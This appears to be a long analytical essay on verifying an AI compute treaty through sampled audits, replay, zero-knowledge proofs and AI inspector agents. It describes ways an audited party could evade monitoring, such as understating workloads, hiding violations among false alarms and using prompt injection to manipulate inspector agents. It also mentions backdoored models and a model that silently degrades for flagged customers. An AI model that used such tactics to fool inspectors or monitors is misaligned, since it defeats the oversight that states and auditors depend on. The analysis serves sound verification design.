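B should sample by GPU-hours to enforce limits on training and large-scale use, but by request to enforce a list of forbidden uses. A request for help with a weapon may take one second of chip time, so B would hardly ever pick it when sampling by GPU-hours.

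B also needs to know how long each workload ran, which it learns from A's manifest. A could understate the chip time of forbidden workloads so that B rarely picks them. Replay gives B an independent estimate for the workloads it checks, and the accounting of total chip time limits how much A can understate overall. Alternatively, B can ignore the manifest and pick hashes at random. Each hash covers a fixed number of packets, so B would be sampling workloads in proportion to their traffic. Large file transfers would then leave fewer short answers in the sample, and B would need the public version of the manifest to exclude the transfers.

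Cankaya favors small units, such as single forward passes instead of whole answers, because they allow more checks for the same amount of processing. One pass may be enough to show that A ran the wrong model, but it reveals almost nothing about whether a conversation was part of a fraud. Small units also reduce processing less than they seem to, because later passes depend on earlier ones. The 400th pass of an answer uses intermediate results from the prompt and from 399 earlier passes, so the auditing environment has to recompute those results unless A stored them and committed to them at the time.

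### Sampling suspicious work more heavily

B can sample some requests at a higher rate than others. Suppose 1% of requests show some warning sign, and this 1% contains half of the 1,000 daily violations. If B uses half of its 11,000 checks on these requests, its daily chance of catching a violation rises from 0.065% to about 1.6%, a factor of 25.

A may learn the warning sign and avoid it. B's chance of detection then falls to about 0.033%, because half of its checks go to requests that A has kept clean. B therefore risks halving its detection probability in return for a possible 25-fold gain, which is worthwhile as long as B keeps a substantial part of its checks for the rest of the traffic.

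Kimpson's current monitor could supply one such sign, since each alarm points to a particular chip at a particular time. A large fleet would produce too many false alarms to investigate one by one, but B could draw a few thousand of its checks from the workloads that A declared for those chips and times. B could use poor scores in approximate replays in the same way.

If B samples some requests at a higher rate than others, it can't apply the 3/n rule to the total number of checks. In the example, 5,500 clean checks of suspicious requests rule out a violating share above 0.055% of that group, or about 93,000 requests. The other 5,500 clean checks give the same percentage limit for the remaining 99% of traffic, where it amounts to more than 9 million requests.

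### Drawing the sample after the records are sealed

These probabilities assume that A can't predict which records B will check. If A knew that B would pick every ten-thousandth request, it could follow the rules for those requests and break them for the others. The draw therefore has to happen after A has committed to the traffic, the manifest and the replay metadata. A can't change them after that, so any false record could be checked.

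*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses the same order, but its check measures how much data an output could hide instead of giving a pass or fail. A random sample estimates the average of that amount well if it varies little between outputs. If A hides all its data in a few outputs, a small sample will probably miss them, just as it would probably miss a few forbidden requests.

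In Cankaya's system, B issues the challenges. B has a strong incentive to make them unpredictable to A, but A can't tell whether B chose them at random. For example, B might concentrate on a defense company's traffic and use deliberate faults in the auditing environment to learn something about it.

The two states could avoid this by drawing the random number together, as they do in the gateway, where each commits to a number before either reveals one. A public formula turns the result into a list of 11,000 records that both sides can compute.

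A should reveal its number before B does. If A went second, it would see the list before B did and could claim a technical breakdown whenever the list contained a violation. When A goes first, B can abort a draw it doesn't like, so the rules should make B forfeit that day's audit if it aborts, instead of letting it draw again.

A joint draw can include the heavier sampling of suspicious work if both sides agree on the categories and rates beforehand. B might also want a small quota of challenges to use on any workloads it chooses, for instance after a whistleblower's tip. B should be able to draw from the same day more than once. Otherwise, A could delete that day's remaining plaintext after one clean audit.

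### What the checks cost

The processing needed for replay, as a share of the fleet, is the sampling rate times the slowdown, meaning how much more processing the replay takes than the original computation. A sampling rate of 0.3% at a tenfold slowdown costs 3% of the fleet, or 6,000 GPUs. For Cankaya's fleet, the formula gives these figures for one replay cluster:

| Checks a day | Sampling rate | Cost at a tenfold slowdown | Cost at a 10,000-fold slowdown |
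|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 0.000065% | About 1 GPU | 1,300 GPUs |
| 1.7 million | 0.01% | 200 GPUs | 200,000 GPUs |
| 51 million | 0.3% | 6,000 GPUs | 6 million GPUs |

A tenfold slowdown is Cankaya's minimum for emulation, and a 10,000-fold slowdown is the pessimistic estimate mentioned earlier. Cankaya notes that the tolerable slowdown depends above all on the sampling rate, and the table shows how strongly. At a 10,000-fold slowdown, 11,000 checks a day would use only 0.65% of the fleet, while 51 million would require 30 more fleets.

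In the three-party auditing environment, each party's cluster repeats the computation, so the compute needed triples. The 3% becomes 9%, nearly all of the 10% that Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept. It would also take 18,000 GPUs, far more than would fit in three racks. At a sampling rate of 0.01%, the three clusters need only 600 GPUs, or 0.3% of the fleet, but B takes a month instead of a day to catch someone who breaks the rules 1,000 times a day. I expect the lower rate to be the better choice for most violations.

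Approximate checks run three to five times as fast as the original generation, so sampling 0.3% of requests takes only 120 to 200 GPUs per cluster. This favors running approximate checks on a wide sample and exact checks on a much smaller subset of it. Screening the content takes additional compute, and could easily take more than the approximate check if another large model has to read every sampled conversation. More checks also produce more false alarms that somebody has to deal with.

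### Thirty projects and a 6% error

An audit can also aim for a much coarser result. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a detailed procedure for the audited compute reports that Lifland recommends. An AI company would log every workload with its GPU-hours, user and chip type. Staff and AI classifiers would then decide whether each workload helps make AI more capable, and the company would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks.

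The aim is to let a company or government limit such capabilities work. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself) by a year. They aren't very confident in any single detail of the proposal.

Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of projects that the company classified as something other than capabilities work. Dean and Larsen suggest 30, drawn in proportion to the compute they use, as in the GPU-hour method above. By the detection formula, finding no misclassified projects among the 30 rules out a misclassified share above 9.5%. In their example of a company that has slowed down, research outside capabilities takes up 11% of all compute, so the undetected part would be at most about 1% of the total. This assumes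 an auditor can always tell what a project is for, but a company under pressure will describe its projects favorably.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. This error is how far the reported division of compute could be from the true one, not the probability of missing a violation. Nobody has tested the estimate in a real audit.

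If the 6% refers to total compute, it would equal 12,000 GPUs in Cankaya's fleet, over 200 times the 56 GPUs that 11,000 clean checks cannot rule out. But this comparison overstates how well random sampling works, because the 56-GPU limit applies only to recorded work and assumes perfect checks. Lifland points out that an audit of compute allocation must show both that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and that there are no hidden uses, and an error in either part makes the published breakdown wrong.

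Two of the attacks that worry Dean and Larsen most are the use of computing outside the company and the misclassification of capabilities work, both of which can happen without deliberate deception. Drawing more samples from the company's log would not help with the first, and would help with the second only if the auditors disagreed with the company's classification when they saw the project.

With an error of 6 percentage points, auditors could still confirm that a company had cut capabilities work from 64% of its compute (the figure in Dean and Larsen's example) to 15%, since the true figure would be at most about 21%. The same error would be far too large for checking that a state runs only approved models, because 12,000 GPUs can serve a forbidden model to millions of people.

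## Zero-knowledge proofs in place of the auditing environment

Replay needs a guarded auditing environment because B has to check a computation on data it isn't allowed to see. With a zero-knowledge proof, A could run the whole computation on its own machines and convince B that a committed model produced a committed output. B's computers would never process A's data, so B couldn't use deliberate faults to leak A's secrets. Nobody would have to install rival machines in A's building or worry about a flaw common to all of them.

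The rest of the system would stay in place, including the taps, the hashes, the random draw and the separate search for undeclared work. Cankaya's draft treats proofs as a fallback to adopt if they mature.

### From committed weights to a finished proof

A proves a statement of the form C(x, w) = y. C is a public program (here, the model's forward pass), x and y are an input and an output that B may see, and w is everything A keeps secret. A customer who wants to know which model answered already has the prompt and the reply, so only the weights have to be in w. But B may see neither the contract nor its summary, so both texts have to be in w too. C then has to include the hashing, so that the proof also ties the texts to what the network tap recorded.

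For the contract request, the steps would be:

1. A commits to the weights. B compares this commitment with the ones on the approved-model list.
2. The parties turn the forward pass into constraints, which are equations between whole numbers. If a model multiplies inputs 2 and 4 by weights 3 and 5 and adds the results, the constraint is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. For functions that simple equations describe badly, such as exponentials, A instead shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.
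3. A runs the model over the recorded prompt and answer in a single pass, commits to the intermediate values and computes a proof that they satisfy every constraint. Random numbers mask whatever the proof would otherwise reveal.
4. B checks the proof against the commitments on an ordinary processor.

B's check takes little computation because a random test can replace a full recalculation. Suppose A claims that W × X = Z, where each is a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Recalculating W × X takes about 69 billion multiplications. B could instead pick a random column of numbers r and compare Z × r with W × (X × r), which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so numbers wrap around at p as hours do at 12, a wrong Z passes with probability at most 1/p. A technique called sumcheck extends this idea so that B needs only commitments to the matrices.

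In practice, A derives the random numbers by hashing its own commitments, so B does not have to send them. But A could then try one false proof after another until it got numbers that let one pass. The numbers therefore have to come from a set so large that even a state could not try enough proofs.

### What B still learns

Most systems of this kind hide the weights but not the architecture, because the number of layers and attention heads determines the constraints. Leading companies often keep these details secret, and a rival could use them to estimate what the model costs to run. Cankaya points to a method by Guo, Qu and colleagues that commits to the architecture instead of publishing it and reveals only the model's approximate size. It works for convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images. Nobody has yet combined it with efficient proofs for large language models, so for now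 A would have to disclose the architecture or stay with the auditing environment.

### From 803 seconds to nine

Early proofs were far too slow. Cankaya cites ZKML, which needed about an hour, 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory to prove one pass of a model with 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM moved the work to GPUs. It took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens by a Llama model with 13 billion weights.

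Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a much faster system, FlashProve, in November and listed compliance with AI pacing rules as one possible use. Rinberg, who had earlier worked out how much data an answer can hide, built it with colleagues at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second, about 43 times zkLLM's rate on an older chip. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

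Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much when the inference servers were busiest. The two workloads are not directly comparable, because the proofs were for the 4-bit weights while the ordinary inference used an 8-bit version of the model on eight H100s. The overhead for a company that serves the 4-bit version could be higher or lower.

FlashProve is a research prototype. According to a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026), neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it. The most restrictive limit for a treaty is request length, which *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives as at most 1,024 tokens. The average request in the OpenRouter study is about six times as long. If B could demand proofs only for requests within this limit, A would put its violations in longer ones.

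### What a clean day of proofs rules out

Cankaya's table of proving budgets uses zkLLM's 803 seconds. The same calculation with FlashProve's speed goes as follows. A batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each takes 221 to 226 seconds on one H100, or about 9.3 seconds per request. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one GPU can produce about 9,300 proofs. By the 3/n rule, a day without a failed proof then gives these limits for the fleet of 200,000 GPUs:

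| Proving GPUs | Share of fleet | zkLLM proofs a day | Violating share ruled out | FlashProve proofs a day | Violating share ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 108 | 2.7% | 9,300 | 0.032% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,080 | 0.28% | 93,000 | 0.0032% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 10,800 | 0.028% | 930,000 | 0.00032% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% | 9.3 million | 0.000032% |

With 100 proving GPUs, the number of violating requests that could go undetected among 17 billion a day falls from nearly 5 million to about 55,000. The new columns assume full batches, requests that fit within the limit, and proofs that catch every violation they cover. They also leave out the extra constraints for the tap's hashes. If longer requests were possible and proving time grew only in proportion to length, a request of 6,000 tokens would take about 54 seconds to prove. The same 100 GPUs would then prove about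 160,000 requests a day and rule out a violating share above 0.0019%.

Cankaya assumed, from zkLLM's results, that a model 100 times as large would need only ten times as much proving time. FlashProve's work grows with the number of weights a token uses, so 100 times as much proving time is the safer assumption. One hundred GPUs would then produce 9,300 proofs a day, which raises the limit back to 0.032%.

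The fleet in the example is also rather slow. It spends about one GPU-second on each request, whereas an overhead of 72 implies only 9.3/72, or 0.13 seconds, for ordinary inference on 1,024 tokens. A fleet that fast would answer about 130 billion short requests a day, and 0.00032% of those is more than 400,000. For planning, it is better to multiply the sampling rate by the overhead, as with replay:

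| Sampling rate | Proofs at 72 times | Proofs at 94 times | Three-cluster replay at a tenfold slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7% of the fleet | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.3% | 22% | 28% | 9% |

At the lower rate, proofs stay just within Cankaya's ideal of 1% of the monitored hardware's cost and need no guarded room, but at the higher rate they are unaffordable. Replay on the original type of chip is far cheaper than proofs at either rate, at about three times the cost of ordinary inference for three clusters.

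B's share of the work is small. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread, so 930,000 proofs a day would need about 230 threads and 17 terabytes of traffic. A chooses the random numbers inside the proofs and could hide data in them, so B should collect and check the proofs at the edge of A's site and send only the verdicts any further.

### Rounding

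Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while production models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of addition. One workaround is to prove a whole-number version of the model, which reduces quality only slightly. In figures that Cankaya cites, the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights rises from 6.520 to 6.528. But the whole-number version will sometimes choose a different word from the one the customer received, and an answer that A computed honestly would then fail the check. If B tolerates such differences, A regains some of the room for hidden messages that exact replay was meant to remove.

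A could instead serve exactly the version it will later prove. *Sable* (2026) takes this approach and defines the whole computation bit for bit, including the random choice of tokens and the point at which an answer stops. But its proofs don't yet hide the secret values, and they are 6 to 27 times as large as FlashProve's. Making them zero-knowledge might not slow proving much. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, which does this for one family of proof systems and makes proving only about 3% slower. It would be harder to persuade companies to run their whole fleets on arithmetic that suits the proof.

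The remaining option is to emulate the chip's rounding inside the proof, which Cankaya calls an open problem. If emulation made proving take ten times as much compute, which is only a guess based on its overhead in ordinary replay, a sampling rate of 0.01% would use about 7% of the fleet.

### Constraints that accept false statements

A proof shows that the numbers satisfy the constraints, so a missing constraint can allow a proof of a false statement. If a system calculates modulo 101, for example, 60 + 60 wraps around to 19, and a cheater could enter 19 as the sum instead of 120. The designers have to add a constraint that keeps every sum below 101. *Sable* needs explicit limits of this kind because it uses a 31-bit prime, about two billion, which a long sum of products can exceed.

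An error like this would be worse for B than a low sampling rate. A cheater who found it could pass every check, and B would have no failed proof to investigate.

FlashProve's developers therefore stated and proved its main security properties in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and showed that it accepts only statements covered by their theorem. A fast verifier in C++ agreed with it on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody still has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express what a treaty needs.

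The program that generates the proofs has had no such formal checking. This matters more to A than to B. A sound verifier rejects false statements even if this program is faulty, but a mistake in the masking could reveal A's secrets to B through the proofs. A could not take those proofs back, so it should audit this program at least as carefully as B audits the verifier.

### Opening only part of the computation

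Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid most of the proving work by checking only a random sample of the computation. The prover commits to the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets it reveal one value without revealing the others. The verifier then checks values along randomly chosen paths through the network. In tests on an image classifier and a Llama model with 7 billion weights, this cut proving times from minutes to seconds or less.

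The saving makes detection less certain, to a degree that depends on the violation. A different model changes almost every value, so a few openings should expose it. But A could change one value and calculate everything after it correctly. A Llama model of this size passes about 131,000 values from layer to layer for each token (32 layers with 4,096 values each). If B opened 100 of them at random, it would have about a 0.08% chance of finding the false one. B would need some 1,300 times as many checks as with a full proof. The method is much better suited to finding unapproved models than to finding small messages hidden in answers.

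The opened values also come from A's model and its customers' conversations. Under a treaty, A would have to either open these values inside the auditing environment or prove that they are correct without revealing them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) partly provides the second option. It proves that a sample of the matrix multiplications is correct while hiding which blocks of weights they used, and the prover never reads the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that a request left inactive.

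### A correct answer to a forbidden request

A can prove that an approved model produced an answer even if that answer helps someone commit fraud. To check the use as well, the parties would have to agree on a screening program, and A would have to prove that program's output on the same hidden text. If the program is a language model as large as the one it screens, this roughly doubles the computation. If it also uses the customer's other conversations for context, A would need a proof for each of those too.

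Zero-knowledge proofs would also require someone to turn each new screening program into constraints and check them for gaps, so the auditing environment can run new software much sooner. The environment also lets the parties examine a flagged conversation further without showing it to B, whereas a proof that the program flagged something gives them little to investigate.

Proofs are therefore most promising for checking models against the approved list, where the question is precise and the same constraints apply to millions of requests. To check for forbidden uses, the parties would probably still need at least one auditing environment, but it could be smaller and hold much less of A's data.

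## Telling rule-breaking from errors and false alarms

Replays and proofs show whether A's record is accurate, but they don't by themselves show whether A broke the rules. A fraud that uses an approved model can leave an accurate record. The record will be wrong if a technician updates a math library and forgets to log it, even though the use may be innocent.

Checking a model against the approved-model list is mechanical. The auditing environment hashes the weights and looks for the hash on the list, and any two machines that run the check correctly will get the same result. Cankaya contrasts this with deciding whether a conversation is evidence of forbidden use and whether a new model should go on the list, which both take judgment. The draft's sample rules suggest a standard set of tests for new models. Software can score the tests, but somebody has to decide whether they cover the dangers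 that matter. A model could also pass them all and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. Cankaya lists detecting backdoors as an open question.

Negotiators can settle some of this in advance by writing narrower rules. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. A ban on "covert influence campaigns" is hard to check, but a rule that "no customer may use the model to run more than 20 social media accounts" mostly requires counting. However, a cheater who knows the exact limit can work around it, for instance by registering many customers with 20 accounts each.

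### AI systems as inspectors

Software also has to make most of these judgments, because there are too many workloads for people to read and A wouldn't let B's staff read them. Internet platforms have screened content automatically for decades, but keyword matching often fails against people who try to evade it. Cankaya therefore expects to use inspector agents, AI systems that examine the evidence inside the auditing environment and return a verdict.

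Hausenloy and Li's early inspector is built on Anthropic's model Claude. It reads a chip's power draw, utilization, memory use, clock speeds and temperature to tell training from inference, and returns a verdict, its confidence and the signals it relied on. Cankaya gives no accuracy figures for it. Rahman and Tajdari's conventional classifier already tells training from inference well using similar readings, except against the best disguises, so it is unclear whether a language model adds anything except an explanation.

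The explanation could also leak A's secrets. A confidence level given as a whole percentage can carry almost 7 bits, and a written list of signals can carry many more. For a treaty, only the verdict should leave the auditing environment.

Judging a conversation's purpose is harder than recognizing training, and may require examining more than one conversation. Anthropic's Clio, another of Cankaya's examples, analyzes how customers use Claude and shows staff only general summaries. It catches coordinated misuse, but Anthropic doesn't let its results trigger enforcement automatically.

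### Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes an inspector that answers questions about private files without releasing them. An audit has four steps:

1. The prover hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so it can't change a file during the audit.
2. The verifier's own AI system breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them one at a time.
3. For each question, the inspector lists, searches and reads the prover's files. It then answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a filter blocks anything else.
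4. The inspector and the prover both sign a running hash of everything they exchanged. The inspector's full reasoning goes into a report that only the prover can decrypt.

An answer chosen from four options carries at most 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. That is too little to reveal a whole 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could reveal one, so the parties also have to limit the number of sessions. In a treaty, 10,000 checks a day with four possible answers each could leak 20,000 bits a day, so the auditing environment would need to combine the answers into one short report, as it would for faults.

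Rowstron tested the inspector on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The test question was whether the code implemented the paper, and the answer was yes for 18 projects, partly for two and no for one. When Rowstron paired each project's code with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the answer was no all 21 times.

Three other questions concerned only the code: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron considers most of those 18 borderline cases.

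As a further check, Rowstron gave a commercial coding tool full access to the code and the papers. It disagreed with 11 of the inspector's original answers, all on those three questions. In one project, the inspector reported insecure homemade cryptography, which the coding tool couldn't find. In another, the inspector rated the code complete and tested, but the coding tool found that the source files were empty shells. If the coding tool was right, the inspector raised a false alarm in the first project and missed a serious defect in the second, where nobody had tried to disguise the files.

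The experiment only simulated the secure hardware, and the inspector sent the files to an outside company's model, so the results measure the inspector's judgment but not whether the files would stay secret. An audit took 56 minutes on average. Auditing a single conversation would take much less time than auditing a whole software project.

Cankaya thinks this software could run in the auditing environment without relying on secure chips. But the clusters there must agree before a verdict can leave, and the 18 changed answers suggest that honest inspectors would often disagree. Many verdicts will therefore be blocked if each party brings its own inspector. Running the same inspector with the same settings on every cluster makes the answers identical, because replay is exact, but any text that causes a wrong verdict on one cluster will then cause it on all of them.

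### Manipulating the inspector

An inspector has to read whatever A's records contain, including any text that someone wrote to influence it. Planting such text is called prompt injection. In the competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 leading models, and over 60,000 succeeded. That is about 3%, but a state needs only one reliable method, and it can test methods in private because its own cluster runs a copy of the inspector.

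Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep manipulative text away from the inspector without making the audit worse, and relies on the evidence the text leaves behind. The prover has to put the text in the files before the audit and sign a record showing that the inspector read it. The verifier can also ask the inspector whether the files contain any attempt at manipulation. In Cankaya's system, the hashes of the traffic preserve the same kind of evidence. But if the manipulation succeeds, the inspector reports nothing wrong, so nobody has a reason to check the evidence.

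*Auditor in a box*, which describes a working prototype of a similar inspector, discusses the problem of rehearsal. A commenter there suggests using a model whose weights the inspected party, A, can't see. A would then have to worry that B had trained the model to leak information through its mistakes. For example, the model might raise a false alarm whenever A's records mention a certain training technique. An appeal would overturn the alarm, but B would still learn that the records mention the technique.

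The same commenter proposes using five models from companies in five countries and deciding the verdict by majority vote. In the auditing environment, every cluster could run all five and calculate the same majority, though this would take five times as much compute. A manipulated text would then have to fool at least three models, and at least three would have to collude to send a signal. A and B would still have to decide who gets to see the weights.

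### Checking old records with newer software

The hashes make later changes to the record detectable, so B can inspect old traffic with newer software. Cankaya argues that this makes manipulation much riskier, since A can test its methods against current software but can't know what future software will detect.

Suppose last year's sample contained five fraudulent conversations, and the inspector had a 20% chance of recognizing each. The chance that it missed all five was 33%. A new inspector with an 80% chance of recognizing each would have a 0.03% chance of missing all five. B could also draw a fresh sample from the same year.

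The new inspector will also make mistakes. At 10,000 checks a day, a year produces 3.65 million records. If the inspector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, B gets 3,650 false alarms at once, many about events that nobody at A's companies remembers. A also has to keep its customers' conversations for years, which makes them a target for thieves. If B discovers a violation only after two years, the harm may already be done.

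A could also block the new software, because the auditing environment runs only programs that both parties have signed. If A suspects that a new inspector program would expose A, it can refuse to sign and claim that the program leaks secrets. The agreement would have to limit the grounds for refusal and let someone else test A's claim.

### False alarms in 10,000 checks a day

Suppose B makes 10,000 checks a day and 0.1% of compliant workloads set off an alarm. That produces about 10 false alarms a day. Suppose also that the inspector recognizes 80% of the violations it examines. The meaning of an alarm then depends on how common violations are:

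| Share of workloads that break the rules | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Same, after a second independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 10 | 89% | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 10 | 7% | 98% |
| 0.001% | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8% | 86% |
| 0.0001% | 0.008 | 10 | 0.08% | 39% |

In the fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day, 0.001% is 170,000 requests, enough for a sizable fraud, but more than 99% of the alarms would be false. If B ran a million checks a day, it would get about 1,000 false alarms, and the percentages would stay the same.

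In the last column, a different inspector with the same error rates examines only the flagged workloads, and B counts an alarm only if both inspectors agree. False alarms fall from 10 a day to one every 100 days. The second check adds very little work because it covers only about ten workloads a day. However, the second inspector also misses 20% of the violations that reach it, so the two together catch 64% of violations instead of 80%. B can make up for this by increasing its first checks from 10,000 to 12,500 a day.

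These figures hold only if the two inspectors make unrelated mistakes. If 10% of the false alarms come from something that misleads both, such as a crime novel that reads like a confession, one false alarm a day remains instead of one every 100 days. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap. Running the same inspector twice with the same settings gives the same answer, so it removes no false alarms.

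If five such inspectors made independent mistakes, a majority vote would catch more of the violations (94%) and raise false alarms less often (about once in 27 years). However, all five would have to examine every sampled workload, not just the flagged ones.

### Faults, bugs and cheating

Even when a replay clearly fails, the result doesn't show why, because a stray cosmic ray, a mistake in the checking software and an attempt to cheat can all produce the same mismatch. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Audits deter less if A can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every bug as a breach. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

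Repeating the check and looking at related records can narrow down the cause:

| Cause | Result when the clusters repeat the check | What related records show |
|---|---|---|
| Random fault in the auditing environment | The mismatch disappears | Nothing unusual |
| Random fault in A's server | The mismatch remains, because the recorded answer is itself wrong | Nothing unusual |
| Failing chip in A's server | The mismatch remains | More mismatches from the same server |
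| Software update missing from the record | The mismatch remains | Similar mismatches in other work since the update |
| Misjudgment by the inspector | The replay matches, but the same inspector raises the alarm again | Alarms about other harmless conversations of the same kind |
| Cheating | The mismatch or alarm remains | Whatever pattern the cheater chose |

A cheater will choose a pattern that looks like an error or a false alarm, so the parties can't use the table to identify cheating by elimination. But an honest A can often prove its innocence. If someone forgot to log an update, for example, A can name the correct version, and the replay should then match bit for bit. A forged answer is very unlikely to match under any plausible correction. The parties should still limit the number of corrections and record each one, since A could otherwise keep trying corrections until one matches.

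A random fault in A's server is harder to prove because no correction to the metadata will reproduce it. B can only compare the number of such cases with the hardware's normal error rate, which somebody has to measure first. Cankaya wants tests before deployment to find the typical false alarms and their causes. The testbed in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* would suit these tests because it runs live workloads. Months without red-team attacks would be as useful as the attacks, because every alarm then would be false.

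A violation can also be real without being A's doing. A customer may use an approved model for fraud without the company's knowledge, and that customer could even be an agent of state B trying to embarrass A. One of the draft's critics notes that an AI model could also misbehave through permitted channels without any human intending it. The agreement has to specify what A must do in such cases, such as blocking the customer within a day of learning about the fraud.

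### Can a cheater hide among the false alarms?

Critics who commented on Cankaya's draft think inspector agents could undermine the whole approach. A covert adversary must avoid being caught even once, but if most alarms are false, one alarm doesn't count as being caught. A could keep the alarms from its violations within the normal false-alarm rate and wait for B to get used to dismissing alarms. One critic adds that the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any later investigation can establish, whoever conducts it.

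The argument is correct if B only counts alarms. At 10 false alarms a day, B expects 3,650 a year, and that total typically varies by about 60 by chance. If A's violations add one alarm a day, the total rises by 365, which B would notice, but one every five days adds only 73, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 checks a day and 80% sensitivity, that lower rate corresponds to about 425,000 forbidden requests a day in the large fleet. A could hide even more if it made the inspector raise false alarms often from the start, so that B accepted a high rate as normal.

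If B follows up each alarm with the second independent check from the table, false alarms fall to about four a year, while A's violations still produce about 58 alarms. So the first detector's error rate doesn't limit the investigation as long as each further step brings in new evidence. For example, a novelist could have written one odd conversation, but finding 500 similar ones from the same customer would rule out that explanation.

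Mechanical checks distinguish rule-breaking from error more reliably. Exact replay produces almost no normal error that could conceal rule-breaking, so B can treat any mismatch that remains after repetition and correction as serious. Approximate replay leaves some room for rule-breaking to pass as normal error, and how much depends on its threshold.

The critics have a stronger case where the rule itself is vague. If A and B disagree about what counts as an influence campaign, they can read the same 500 conversations and still disagree about whether the rule was broken. More evidence or a better inspector won't settle that disagreement.

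### From a failed check to a finding

Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure that reveals more at each stage and ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. The draft doesn't set out its steps. A possible sequence combines ideas from several proposals:

| Step | What it can settle | What the AI proposals leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check on other machines | Random faults in the auditing environment | How many repetitions, and who hears about them |
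| Let A correct the record or add context | Clerical errors and misjudgments | The deadline, and the standard of proof |
| Open related records | Whether the case is isolated | How many, and who chooses them |
| Inspect the hardware | Failing chips, altered equipment | Who takes custody of the parts, and what inspectors may see |
| Refer the case to a joint body | Disputes that remain | Its members, its powers and what happens if A ignores it |

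The second step is the most developed. *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeals process based on the idea that if an alarm is false, some evidence would show it. The accused party has a limited time to supply that evidence or suggest another question whose answer would clear it. The inspector evaluates the appeal inside the box, using instructions that both sides have signed. A public log records successful and failed appeals, so others can see if a party keeps trying slightly different explanations.

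An accused party can appeal an alarm only if it knows about it, and commercial providers don't always tell their customers. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the June 2026 system card for Anthropic's model Fable said that the model's performance would silently get worse if a classifier detected that it was being used to develop frontier language models. A customer flagged by mistake would not have been told that there was an alarm to appeal.

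For rival states, *Auditor in a box* is too optimistic in claiming that appeals can resolve basically any dispute. An honest A may have no evidence to offer after a random fault, or may have to reveal a military secret to explain a conversation. The proposal also relies on secure chips and, after a confirmed attempt at manipulation, on remedies such as a lawsuit, which rival states can't count on.

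If the appeal fails, B can ask for related records, such as other work from the same customer, server or day. If 10% of these also break the rules, checking just 30 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one violation. B shouldn't be able to choose the group freely, because it could then use an alarm to search the records of a customer that interests its spies.

Hardware inspection has a precedent in nuclear arms control. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how, for two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked a plant in Utah. A large container gave inspectors the right to a closer look but didn't prove a violation, and both sides had agreed in advance on what would trigger an inspection and how it would be done. The article leaves it to the treaty whether a failed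 AI audit is followed up with a third party's computer or a team of inspectors.

Disagreement about such closer looks can also prevent a treaty. In the early 1960s, seismometers couldn't always distinguish a small underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections a year to allow for doubtful cases. The treaty they signed in 1963 therefore left out underground tests. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, presents this as a lesson for AI agreements. A and B might likewise have to leave out rules about forbidden uses at first and start with rules that software can check mechanically.

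The last step is a joint body. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 31 agreements. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspect each other. In almost half of the multilateral ones, international institutions carry out the inspections. Findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated (Uppsala University, 2026). An agreement between only A and B would probably rely on mutual inspection, perhaps with outside experts for technical disputes.

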